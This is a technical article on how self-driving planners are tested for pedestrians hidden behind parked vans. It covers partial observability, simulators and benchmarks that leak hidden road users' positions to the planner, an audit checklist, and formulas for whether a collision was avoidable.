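# Hidden pedestrians and self-driving planners: testing safety without assuming the car sees everything

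## What a self-driving car can see, and what its planner is told

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses the car's path and speed. It works from a description of the street that other software builds from sensor readings, and that description is always incomplete. Suppose a car is passing a van parked at the kerb at 50 km/h when a child steps into the road from in front of the van. Until that step, the van is between the child and every sensor on the car.

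A simulator, however, has the child's exact position and speed from the start. If a tester passes those numbers to the planner, the simulated car brakes in time for a child whom no real car could have detected, and the planner looks safer than it is. The shortcut can also be unfair to a careful planner, because slowing down beside a van looks like wasted time in a test where the planner already receives the position of anyone hidden behind it. This shortcut is common in research planners and benchmarks, although a robotaxi on a public road has to rely on its sensors.

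### From sensors to planner

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. For sensing, lidar measures distance with laser pulses and captures three-dimensional shape. Cameras pick up colour and can read signs, while radar measures speed and works through rain and fog that would obscure a camera's view. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo argues from its experience that safe driverless operation at scale needs all three. Combining them does little to reveal the child behind the van, because all three mostly detect the van.

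Perception begins with detection, which finds objects in the current frame. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that a detector typically outputs only a box and a class label for each object and drops the rest of the scene. A human driver could infer a good deal from seeing a football roll out from under the van, but a planner can infer almost nothing if it receives only a box labelled "unknown". Tracking then links detections from frame to frame, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. When a person has only just appeared, the system therefore has her position before it has a reliable estimate of her speed. Finally, the predictor forecasts where each tracked road user will move over the next several seconds.

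The planner in Autoware, an open-source driving system, receives a message describing detected objects. According to Autoware's *Perception* documentation, the message gives each object's probability of existing, its class and the probability of that class, its shape, and its position, velocity and acceleration with their estimated errors. It also gives several predicted paths for each object, each with a confidence value.

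While the child stands behind the van, this message has an entry for the van and none for the child. A planner that reads only the object list cannot distinguish an empty pavement from one the sensors cannot see. Autoware provides that information in a separate output called an occupancy grid, which helps only if the planner uses it. The grid is a map of small cells, each with a probability that it holds an obstacle. Cells the sensors cannot see count as "unknown". Autoware's *Perception component design* describes such blind spots as places where "dynamic objects can jump out".

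Many newer systems have blurred these stages. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) points out that compact interfaces lose information and let errors build up from stage to stage. An end-to-end system tries to avoid this by learning to go from sensor data to driving as a single problem. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved in 2024 to a single network that turns camera input into vehicle controls. Waymo's system is somewhere between the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its perception stage passes on recognisable objects together with learned embeddings (long lists of numbers that can hold context a box leaves out), and a separate layer checks the trajectories that the driving model produces. A richer interface can preserve information about the rolling football, but it can't recover the child, because no light or laser pulse from the child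 has reached the car.

### Full and partial observability

Full observability is the assumption that the planner receives the true state of every relevant road user. Under partial observability, some of that information is hidden, late or wrong.

The standard mathematical form of the second condition is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has sets of states *S*, actions *A* and observations *O*. A transition function *T*(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. An observation function *Z*(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observing *o* after action *a* leads to *s′*. A reward function scores the results, and a discount factor makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

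Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, built one for almost exactly the van scene. Their state combines the car's speed and position in its lane with the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, which gives about 1.5 million combinations. The actions range from gentle acceleration to braking at 4 m/s², and include small sideways movements. In their observation function, the car always detects a pedestrian in the open, never detects one behind an obstacle, and measures a detected pedestrian's position, speed and direction with some random error.

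Since the planner never receives *s* itself, it keeps a belief *b*, a probability for every possible state. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right moves the old belief forward in time. Multiplying by *Z* then gives more weight to states that would have made the observation likely and less to the others. The ∝ sign means the results still need to be scaled to add up to one.

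In an invented example, the planner starts with a 5% belief that a child is beside the road at a certain spot, and the detector reports nobody there. If the spot is in plain view and the detector finds nine in ten visible people, the belief falls to about 0.5%, because the detector would probably have found a child. If the spot is behind the van, the belief stays at 5%, because the detector would report nobody whether or not a child was there. The report is the same in both cases, so the difference in belief comes only from the observation function.

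If the observation equals the state, *Z* is 1 for the true state and 0 for every other, so a single update puts all the belief on the true state. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) contrasts this with a POMDP, where the agent has to act on noisy observations. The 5% disappears, and the car no longer has any reason to remember earlier observations, slow down for a person who may not exist, or move over for a better view past the van. It yields if there is a child and otherwise drives on at the speed limit.

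Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated this difference with a large vehicle hiding a pedestrian on a crossing. A controller with perfect sensing, which Thornton calls the oracle, yielded to the hidden pedestrian at once. A simple rule, which cut speed according to how much of the road was hidden, slowed the car but then let it speed up again, and the car narrowly missed the pedestrian. A POMDP controller avoided that near miss, but it crept up behind the obstructing vehicle at about 2 m/s and got too close to steer round it. Thornton judged it too conservative. This is one simulated crossing with hand-set rewards, so it can't be used to rank the methods, but it shows that the oracle's smooth drive is a poor guide to what a car with real sensors could have done.

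Planning with a full belief takes a lot of computation, and the approximations used to reduce it can bring back the assumption of full observability. Thornton and Schratter and colleagues both use a method called QMDP, which computes the value of each action as if all uncertainty will vanish after one time step. The planner still slows for a child who may be there, but it assigns no value to a manoeuvre whose only benefit is a better view, because the calculation already assumes a perfect view from the next step on.

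### How a car loses a pedestrian

Occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's line of sight, is only one reason a pedestrian can be missing from the planner's input. It depends on geometry, so it changes as the car moves. A car that keeps further from the van sees past the van's front corner sooner. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating hidden hazards in recorded traffic, calls the moment a person first becomes visible the exposure. In its tests, the exposure is the first of three consecutive frames in which rays from the car's sensor reach some part of the person.

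Sensors have a limited range and field of view, so they can miss a pedestrian even when nothing blocks the view. Ma and colleagues count nobody as visible beyond 80 metres, and Thornton's simulated lidar reached 70 metres ahead and 8 metres to each side, so neither model would detect a man walking onto the road 100 metres away. These limits are modelling choices, and current hardware has a much longer range. Waymo (2024) described a suite of 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views up to 500 metres. Close to the car, a roof sensor can miss a toddler standing by the bumper because the child is below its field of view.

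A person in plain view can also be missing from the list the planner receives. The detector may miss a woman in a dark coat beside a dark van, merge the two into one object, or label her as a post, so that the predictor will treat her as stationary. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) inserted artificial pedestrians into street scenes reconstructed from real recordings, and the driving model UniAD detected 69% of them. Without a step that repaired flaws in the rendered images, it detected 54%. The gap shows how much detection depends on image quality, but neither figure gives the miss rate on real streets, because the rendering caused some of the misses.

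The planner also receives its information late. Schratter and colleagues assume a delay of 200 milliseconds between a change in the world and the matching update to the tracked object. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time. When the child has just stepped out, the planner's input still places her at the edge of the van, where she was a fifth of a second ago.

Finally, the software can lose track of someone it has already detected. Suppose a man starts to cross and a cyclist passes in front of him, so the detector misses him for half a second. If the tracker deletes him, he gets a new identity when he reappears, with no history of movement. Autoware includes a component that uses the tracking results to keep objects that a detector briefly misses. A POMDP belief does something similar without any special provision, because the probability that the man is there spreads over the places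 he could have reached while the cyclist hid him.

It matters which of these limits a model includes, because a planner can be called a POMDP and still not account for a person hidden behind a van. The rules of Schratter and colleagues cover occlusion and measurement error, and their simulation adds delay, but their observation function leaves out the case where the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view. *PORCA* (2018), on driving among many pedestrians, describes its observation function as a model of the robot's sensing noise, which is narrower still.

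Nearly all of these problems are worse for pedestrians. They are small, so they return fewer pixels and laser points than a car at the same distance, and a parked van hides them completely. They also spend much of their time right next to parked vehicles, where they are hard to separate from the background; Waymo (2026) advertises a lidar that can distinguish pedestrians near larger objects such as vehicles. And they can stop or turn round within a step. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives its simulated hidden pedestrian five behaviours: dithering in the road, starting slowly and then speeding up as the car gets close, turning back, stopping abruptly halfway, and rushing out from cover at the last moment. A predictor that has tracked the pedestrian for only half a second has little data for telling these behaviours apart. Pedestrians also have no bodywork or airbag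 to protect them, so a prediction error that would cause a dented door between two cars can kill a pedestrian.

### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and replay

Testing planners with real children in the road would be too dangerous, so much of the evidence comes from recordings and simulation. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), a planning benchmark built on 1,500 hours of human driving, sets out the main kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory at every time step, and the benchmark scores it largely by how closely it matches what the human driver did. The proposal never moves the car, so if the human braked for a child and the planner would have driven on, the planner loses some points but starts the next time step from the human's position, with the car already slowing.

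In closed-loop simulation, the planner's own actions change what happens next. A car that fails to brake is closer to the child a moment later, and small errors can grow into situations that the recording never contained. Planners with good open-loop scores therefore do not reliably do well in closed-loop simulation. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) gives a stark example in Qwen-Drive, a planner further trained with reinforcement learning.

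The planner's open-loop score rose slightly. *When the Score Becomes the Target* reports that in closed loop with reactive traffic, the planner's score fell from 0.766 to 0.408 and its collisions rose from 13 to 57.

A closed-loop test also needs a rule for how other road users move. The simplest is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Caesar and colleagues call this non-reactive closed-loop testing, and reserve "reactive" for tests in which a model controls the other road users. Waymo instead calls the replay of recorded data open-loop simulation, because the surrounding traffic does not respond to the car. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with replay, so that the results are reproducible and do not depend on the quality of the traffic model.

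The drawback of replay is that recorded vehicles can crash into a car that does something sensible. Li and colleagues ran four planners through 656 pairs of episodes, with one episode in each pair using replay and the other using reactive traffic, which brakes for an obstruction. Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 with replay to 9 with reactive traffic, and nearly all of the 195 were recorded vehicles rear-ending the tested car. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues say nobody has yet checked whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

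Replay also makes the child in the van example step out at the recorded second, even if the tested car has slowed and is still 40 metres away, or has already gone by. Ma and colleagues object that testers can then study each encounter only with its recorded timing. Simulated pedestrians that react to the car avoid this problem, but they rely on assumptions about how people behave. Li and colleagues assume that pedestrians decide when to cross based on the gap to the approaching car and whether it is yielding, and that they may hesitate, run or retreat once they are in the road.

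None of these choices determines what information the planner receives. A closed-loop test with perfectly lifelike traffic can still give the planner the positions of people hidden behind vans. Recorded data can also include more than a car could perceive. The road users in nuPlan come from an offline perception system whose tracking is non-causal, meaning that it can use later frames, which a car on the road doesn't yet have, to work out where someone was in earlier ones.

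## Finding where a planner or a test assumes complete knowledge

Tracing how a hidden pedestrian's position could reach the planner can show whether a driving system assumes full observability. The simulator may put that position directly into the object list. If the simulation replays recorded traffic, the recording may include people the tested car could not see, or omit people who were there. The predictor may have learned from tracks cleaner than any sensor would produce. If the planner learned by copying a teacher, the teacher may have seen things the planner cannot.

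### The simulator's object list

The clearest case is a planner that gets its information about other road users directly from the simulator. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a system that pairs a rule-based planner with a large vision-language model and drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Twenty times a second, the program reads the exact position, velocity, heading, size and type of every vehicle and pedestrian within 60 metres. Pal writes that "Perception is not modeled" and explains that the program filters objects by range but not by visibility, so the planner receives the position of a pedestrian behind a parked truck.

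For example, a child might be standing still behind a van, 12 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres to the side. Patronus labels a pedestrian "uncertain" if she is moving slower than 1.2 m/s, less than 15 metres ahead and less than 4 metres to the side, and it then consults its language model more often. If the child comes within 5 metres ahead and 2.2 metres to the side, a safety rule applies full braking. Both reactions would look like good judgement in a log, but on a real street neither could begin until she came out from behind the van.

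A planner that uses cameras can still receive information about road users the cameras can't see. The language model in Patronus receives four camera images, in which the van would hide the child, but it also receives a text description of the ten nearest road users, drawn from the simulator's list. A reviewer who checked only the camera input would miss that the text can reveal the hidden child.

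*Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner designed specifically for pedestrian safety, but it also assumes that the car has detected every pedestrian. A language model chooses manoeuvres from a written description of the scene, compiled from positions and speeds in the traffic simulator SUMO. The planner also looks up similar past encounters using five numbers: the pedestrian's distance ahead, distance to the side and speed, the car's speed, and the time to collision. If the car has not detected a pedestrian, the planner has only the car's speed. With this memory, a small model called Gemma3-1B avoided a collision in 96% of 50 episodes, against 72% without it, but this large improvement applies only to pedestrians whose positions the planner receives.

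PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner at the core of the entry that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, has the same dependence. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) state that their methods rely on ground-truth perception, with no missed detections. PDM-Closed takes each road user's direction and speed from the simulator and assumes that both stay constant for eight seconds. It then builds fifteen candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions in the lane. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard instead.

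All of these steps depend on the list. A child who is missing from it gets no forecast, so the planner predicts no collision with her for any of the fifteen candidates, and the emergency brake doesn't react to her. If the lane is otherwise clear, the candidate that passes the van at the full speed limit makes the most progress and will probably be chosen. In effect, the planner assumes the unseen area is empty. Ordinary testing doesn't expose this assumption because the simulator lists everybody, so the assumption never causes a mistake there.

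### People the recording car never saw

PDM-Closed runs in nuPlan, where the object list comes from real traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how the nuPlan team made that list for the released version, which covers 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A large neural network detected objects in the recording car's lidar data, a tracker joined the detections into tracks, and another network refined the bounding boxes around vehicles. The team left out heavy rain and night driving because they would have lowered the quality of the labels. Heavy rain and darkness also make pedestrians harder for a car to detect, so the benchmark lacks some of the conditions in which a planner most needs to allow for undetected pedestrians.

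A list made this way gives the planner too much information about some people. Suppose the tested car drives more slowly than the recording car did and is two seconds behind it. The planner receives the position of a man the recording car has already detected, even though a van still blocks the tested car's view of him. The tracker also uses later frames, so a child's track can have an accurate velocity from the moment she first appears.

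Other people are missing from the recording altogether. A child who stayed behind the van until the recording car had gone by returned no laser points, so she has no track and never appears in the simulation, where no planner can hit her. A planner that passes the van at 50 km/h gets the same collision result as one that passes it at 25 km/h, and the faster planner makes better progress. Hiding occluded people from the planner's input can't correct this because the child isn't in the recording, so the tester has to add a pedestrian to the simulation.

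Karnchanachari and colleagues tested how much imperfect perception matters. They compared their offline labels with the output of an online detector, measured the typical differences, and added random noise of that size to the dimensions and poses of the road users. The score of UrbanDriver, a learned planner, fell from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of UrbanDriver trained on noisy data did worse in both conditions, scoring 0.60 on clean inputs and 0.59 on noisy ones. These small drops don't show that planners can do without near-perfect perception, because the noise only moved, turned and resized boxes. A planner can still brake for a child whose box is 30 centimetres out of place, but the test did not measure what happens when the child is missing from the planner's input.

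A newer version of the benchmark might be expected to close the gap. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the simple rule-based cars in nuPlan's reactive test with learned ones that change lanes, give way and edge round obstacles more as human drivers do. In their notation, the tested car's next state is

s⁰ₜ₊₁ = C(π(m, x))

where π is the planner, C is the controller that carries out its plan, m is the map and x is the past trajectories of all road users. Each state in x includes an exact position, heading, velocity, length and width. Peng and colleagues describe no visibility filter, so nuPlan-R leaves the planner's inputs as they were.

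Replacing the rule-based cars with learned traffic changes the planners' ranking. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 out of 100, while a learned planner called Diffusion-Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. More realistic traffic improves a benchmark, but a reader still has to check separately what information the planner receives and how the pedestrians are simulated. The original nuPlan replays pedestrians' recorded movements even in its reactive test, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

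### The tracks behind the predictor

A planner that runs on live sensor data can still assume complete knowledge if its predictor does. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, that benchmarks and methods tend to assume perfect, noise-free input from perception. A predictor trained only on complete tracks has no training examples of a person who has just come into view.

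That is the child's situation just after she steps out. Suppose the predictor requires fifteen frames of history and the car has three. The software has to fill in the other twelve. If it repeats her first position, the track shows someone who stood at the edge of the van and has barely started to move, which looks like the track of a person waiting to cross. The planner may then brake a few tenths of a second too late. PDM-Closed needs no history because it assumes constant velocity, but it still needs a velocity. If a real tracker started new tracks at zero speed, PDM-Closed would forecast a child standing at the kerb for the next eight seconds.

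Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, measured how missing frames affect programs that predict whether a pedestrian will cross. They note that existing programs typically rely on complete observation sequences. They gave each program fifteen frames, with one to five blanked out at random. On PIE, a dataset of street video, PCPA's accuracy fell from 0.83 with one frame missing to 0.70 with five. The accuracy of TrEP, which uses only the pedestrian's box and the car's speed, fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues' own model, which reconstructs the missing frames before predicting, fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

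A designer can therefore do a good deal about gaps in a track, but the experiment is only a rough stand-in for a child stepping out from behind a van. Because the gaps fell at random, a predictor would usually have frames on both sides of each one, and it always had at least ten frames in total. It would have no earlier frames of the child, and reconstructing a walk that was entirely hidden is much harder than filling a gap between two known positions.

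The opposite problem arises when a visible pedestrian becomes hidden. Say a woman walking along the pavement towards a crossing passes behind a parked lorry. A human driver would expect her to come out at the other end. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that end-to-end driving models often stop tracking such a person, and traced part of the cause to the training data. The study used nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. Developers usually filter out labelled road users with no lidar points before training. The standard scoring then counts a prediction of a fully hidden person as a false alarm. A model that deletes the woman as soon as the lorry covers her therefore scores better than one that keeps track of her.

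Papais and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes are unobservable at any one time. This includes both vehicles and people, whether they are hidden behind something or outside the sensors' range or field of view. The estimate depends partly on paths the researchers filled in by interpolating between sightings or extending a path briefly after the last one.

They used these filled-in paths as extra training labels for SparseDrive, an existing camera-based model, and added a memory component that updates its estimate of each road user over time without needing new evidence from the images. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. For hidden road users, the original SparseDrive scored 0, and adding the memory component without the new labels left the score at 0. The new labels alone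 raised it to 0.021, the labels and component together raised it to 0.126, and the complete BeyondSight system reached 0.249. An auditor should therefore not accept a memory component as proof that a model keeps track of hidden people, because the component may never learn to do so if the training labels leave them out.

To test whether this helps the planner, Papais and colleagues selected 600 samples in which a hidden road user would come within 12 metres of the car's planned path over the next four seconds. SparseDrive's plans differed from the human driver's path by 0.64 metres on average, and BeyondSight's by 0.56 metres. The collision rate was 0.163 for SparseDrive and 0.08 for BeyondSight.

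The collision rate halved, but from 0.163 to 0.08, and both numbers are tiny. Papais and colleagues give collision rates as percentages in their main results. If these two are also percentages, 0.163% of 600 samples is about one collision, and 0.08% is about half of one, which is possible because the rate is an average over several time horizons. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The test was also open-loop. The reduction in distance from the human path is better supported, since it matches the improvement on the full validation set, from 0.61 to 0.54 metres, but staying close to a human path is only indirect evidence of safety. The method can only help with people the car has already seen, so it could help with the woman behind the lorry but not with the child who was behind the van from the start.

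### The teacher's inputs

Many learned planners depend indirectly on the simulator's object list, because they learned from a program that received it. In a method called learning by cheating, a privileged expert drives through a simulator using the true state of everything around it. The expert can drive very well because it doesn't have to infer that state from sensor data. A student then learns to produce the same driving from camera and lidar data.

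In an invented set of 100 parked vans, three hide a child who is about to step out. The expert brakes for those three and passes the other 97 at full speed. All 100 scenes look alike to the student's sensors, so it cannot learn which three call for braking. If its training favours the most common response, it will pass every van at full speed. If its training favours the average, it will slow down very slightly at all of them, which is too little to save anyone. The three unexplained stops are confusing, but the 97 full-speed passes do more harm because they teach the student that driving fast past a van is safe. The expert drove fast only because it knew nobody was there, and with only the student's view it would have slowed down at all 100.

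In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the teacher loses some of this advantage. They started with PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA, as the teacher and TransFuser++, which drives from cameras and lidar, as the student. They changed PDM-Lite in two ways and named the new version LEAD.

One set of changes restricted what the expert could respond to. It no longer received information about road users outside the student's camera view, with allowances for their size, the weather and the time of day. It obeyed only traffic lights in the camera's view. It also held its speed to the lower of the posted limit and the typical speed of nearby traffic, because the student could not always see the speed signs.

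The other changes made the expert drive as if its measurements were less certain. It braked for nearby visible hazards, even when exact speeds would have shown that it could pass safely. It slowed down at night and in heavy rain. When turning across oncoming traffic, it treated approaching vehicles as larger than they were, which left more room for error.

Nguyen and colleagues collected a new dataset with the same size and coverage as the old one and trained the same student on it. They measured the result with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The ± figures show the spread across three separately trained students.

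| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student taught by PDM-Lite | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Student taught by LEAD | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The student's score rose by half on the long routes and by a little over one point on the short ones. The student's design and the amount of data were the same, so the improvement came from the teacher. The two experts' own driving scores were almost identical and gave no reason to prefer LEAD, so testing the teacher alone can't reveal this fault.

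Nguyen and colleagues did not test the two sets of changes separately, so the share of the gain that came from visibility is unknown. The driving score also combines every kind of infraction, so the rise of 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 does not measure pedestrian safety. Their final system reached 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive, but it also had a redesigned student, clearer route instructions, more data and additional sensors.

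The filter may also miss some hidden road users. Nguyen and colleagues count reactions to occluded road users as part of the problem, but the rule in their main text excludes road users outside the camera view, and their example is a pedestrian behind the car. A child behind a van up ahead is within the camera's field of view, though no camera can see her. A filter that checked only the angle would not exclude her. Anyone who adopts this approach should make sure the filter tests the line of sight.

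### The case for perfect information

There are good reasons to test a planner with perfect information. Baimbetova and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out occlusion, sensor noise and a limited field of view, but defend it as a controlled, reproducible way to study decisions separately from perception. Pal makes a similar argument. If a car with flawless inputs hits a pedestrian, the fault must lie in the planning or control, whereas with a full set of simulated sensors, someone has to work out whether the detector, tracker, predictor or planner was to blame. With perfect inputs, the simulator also doesn't have to produce realistic camera and lidar data, and runs are easier to repeat exactly.

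This defence works best when the planner fails. A planner that hits a child whose position it had all along has a serious defect that better sensors won't fix. A success is weaker evidence, because the planner may have used information it would not have on the road. Pal accepts this, calling scores from perfect perception "an upper bound" on what the same planner could achieve with real sensors. Pal adds that safety margins chosen without noise may be too tight, and plans to add missed detections and visibility-based occlusion to the simulation.

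It is sensible to read the score as an upper bound, but it doesn't show how far real performance falls below that bound. A planner that scores higher than another with perfect information could still do worse on a street full of parked vans. Dauner and colleagues report that PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 in nuPlan's non-reactive test, against 94 for a replay of the human drivers' trajectories. The human drivers had only an ordinary view of the road, while PDM-Closed had the complete list, so the near tie gives little reason to think that the two would be equally safe beside a parked van.

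A score under full observability is also not a mathematical bound on what a more careful planner could do with less information. An ideal planner can never do worse with more information, because it could ignore the extra, but an actual planner might. LEAD completed 96.6% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, while PDM-Lite, which had more information, completed 92.3%. LEAD's more cautious braking rules may explain the difference.

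### An audit checklist

An auditor with access to the software can do most of the following in a simulator, with one parked van and one pedestrian.

- Stand the pedestrian behind the van and print everything the planner receives, including text prompts and the inputs to any emergency brake. If she appears anywhere, the system has a leak. A limit on range or camera angle is no substitute for a line-of-sight check.
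- Take the pedestrian away and drive past the spot twice, with and without the van. If the car's speed and position are the same both times, the planner is probably treating the hidden area as empty.
- Have the pedestrian step out, and compare the predictor's forecast after three frames with its forecast from a full history.
- Walk the pedestrian behind the van and out at the other end. Check whether she stays in the planner's input while hidden, and whether she has the same identity when she reappears.
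- For a learned planner, find out what its teacher received and whether the training labels left out hidden people. A high score for the teacher answers neither question.
- For recorded traffic, find out whether the labels used later frames, and count the pedestrians who first appear from behind something close to the car. If there are none, the recording cannot test for this danger until someone adds them.

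## Calculating whether a suddenly appearing pedestrian can be avoided

When a simulated car hits a child who stepped out from behind a van, the planner may have driven badly, or the child may have appeared too late for any driver to stop. Two short formulas help tell these cases apart. The first gives the time the car needs to stop, and the second gives the time it has, which depends on where the van stands and how fast the child moves.

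### The time a car needs to stop

The reaction window, W, is the time from exposure to the moment of contact if the car does not respond. A car at speed v is therefore a distance vW from the point of contact when the child first becomes visible. It covers vt during the response delay t, while the software detects her, changes the plan and applies the brakes. It covers another v²/(2a) while braking at a constant rate a. It stops in time if

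vW ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

Dividing by v gives

W ≥ t + v/(2a)

With a 0.5-second delay and braking at 8 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road), a car needs a window of 1.02 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.37 seconds at 50 km/h.

Suppose the window is only 0.9 seconds. Neither car can stop, but the speed at impact follows from the same quantities:

v_impact² = v² − 2av(W − t)

The slower car hits the child at about 14 km/h and the faster one at about 37 km/h. Assuming the cars weigh the same, the faster one had 2.8 times the kinetic energy of the slower one before braking and has about 6.5 times as much at impact. A test that records only "collision" for both cars misses most of the difference between them.

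A car can avoid a collision without stopping if it swerves or the pedestrian gets across first. Late braking gives the pedestrian little extra time to cross. With a window of 0.9 seconds, full braking from 50 km/h delays the car's arrival by about 0.06 seconds, in which time a child walking at 1.4 m/s moves 9 centimetres.

The formula also takes the car's speed as given, so it can classify a collision as unavoidable even if the car could have avoided it by driving slower. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, point out the same problem in the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules require the car to avoid a crossing pedestrian only if the time to collision is above a minimum that rises with the car's speed, so a faster car has to avoid fewer collisions. For a pedestrian who comes out from behind an obstruction,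 the rules require the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact, which Graubohm and colleagues consider physically impossible in some cases. With the delay and braking used here, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes about 1.06 seconds, and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van would often leave the car less time than that.

### The time the car has

We can find the window from an overhead view of the street. The car drives straight ahead, with its sensor midway between its sides, and passes a van parked on the right. A line from the sensor through the van's far corner on the traffic side, continued towards the pavement, marks the edge of what the sensor can see. The child walks towards the road from beyond the van and becomes visible when she reaches this line.

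At that moment the corner is a distance D ahead of the sensor and a distance g to the side of the sensor's path. The line moves g sideways for every D forwards. If the child crosses the road a distance s beyond the corner, the line is g(1 + s/D) from the sensor's path at the place where she meets it. The near side of the car is only h from that path, where h is half the car's width. She therefore walks the difference between the two before contact, and at speed u this takes

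W ≈ (g(1 + s/D) − h)/u

The result is approximate because the calculation treats the child as a point moving straight across at constant speed. Graubohm and colleagues use a more detailed model that allows for half the width of a person's body. They let the hidden person take the shortest path to the car's lane, even if that path cuts across the corner of the parked vehicle, because many vehicles have rounded corners.

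For example, let h be 1 metre and suppose the child comes out right against the van, so s/D is close to zero. If g is 2.0 metres, there is 1 metre between the side of the car and the van. Rearranging the stopping condition gives the highest speed from which the car can stop, v = 2a(W − t).

| Distance g | Person's speed u | Window W | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.4 m/s (walking) | 0.71 s | 12 km/h |
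| 2.5 m | 1.4 m/s (walking) | 1.07 s | 33 km/h |
| 2.0 m | 2.8 m/s (running) | 0.36 s | none |
| 2.5 m | 2.8 m/s (running) | 0.54 s | 2 km/h |

Half a metre of extra room nearly triples the car's safe speed when the child is walking. The delay takes up 0.5 of the original 0.71 seconds, leaving 0.21 for braking, and the extra half metre adds 0.36 seconds of braking time. A planner that moves over before reaching the van can therefore improve safety as much as one that slows down a lot.

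Prompt braking barely helps the running child. Even with the wider gap, a car at 50 km/h brakes for less than 0.04 seconds before hitting her at 49 km/h. A planner can help her only by slowing the car or moving it over before she appears.

Graubohm and colleagues note that the European consumer test for a child emerging from behind a parked vehicle uses 5 km/h, or about 1.4 m/s, as do the EU's collision-avoidance tests for automated vehicles. Young children can run at twice that speed. The two speeds in the table are close to these. Doubling the speed halves the window, so a car that passes these tests may be unable to avoid a running child.

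Ignoring s/D underestimates the window, which is cautious, but the error can be large. If the corner is 10 metres ahead, g is 2.0 metres and a walking child crosses half a metre beyond the corner, including the term adds only 0.07 seconds. If she crosses 3 metres beyond it, including the term lengthens the window from 0.71 to 1.14 seconds.

The term also matters for slow cars, because a slow car is close to the corner when the child appears, which gives its sensor a wider-angled line of sight past the corner. Suppose the sensor is 1.5 metres behind the front bumper and the child crosses 1 metre beyond the corner. Solving the two formulas together then gives a highest safe speed of about 24 km/h instead of 12. Before calling a particular collision unavoidable, a tester should therefore keep the term and use the car's actual position when the child appears.

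### Response delay and road grip

The delay shortens the window by the same amount. With braking at 8 m/s², every extra tenth of a second lowers the highest safe speed by almost 6 km/h. For the walking child and the wider gap, a car with a delay of 0.2 seconds can stop from 50 km/h, while one with a delay of 1 second can stop only from 4 km/h. The delay should include the time the brakes take to reach full force. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) models this build-up as a steady rise, which has about the same effect as waiting half its length and then braking fully.

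Ma and colleagues measured the effect of delay in traffic scenes more varied than one van and one child. For each generated hazard, their program searched a library of 1,316 manoeuvres, including swerves and changes of speed, for a safe one that started at the moment of exposure. It found a safe manoeuvre in 484 of the tests they examined, which they labelled Reactive. When the car had to wait 0.3 seconds before acting, 85.1% of those tests still had a safe manoeuvre, and with a wait of 0.5 seconds, 78.1% did. The half-second delay used above therefore made about one in five of these hazards unavoidable with the manoeuvres in the library. The search also had an advantage over any real planner because it used everyone's actual future movements.

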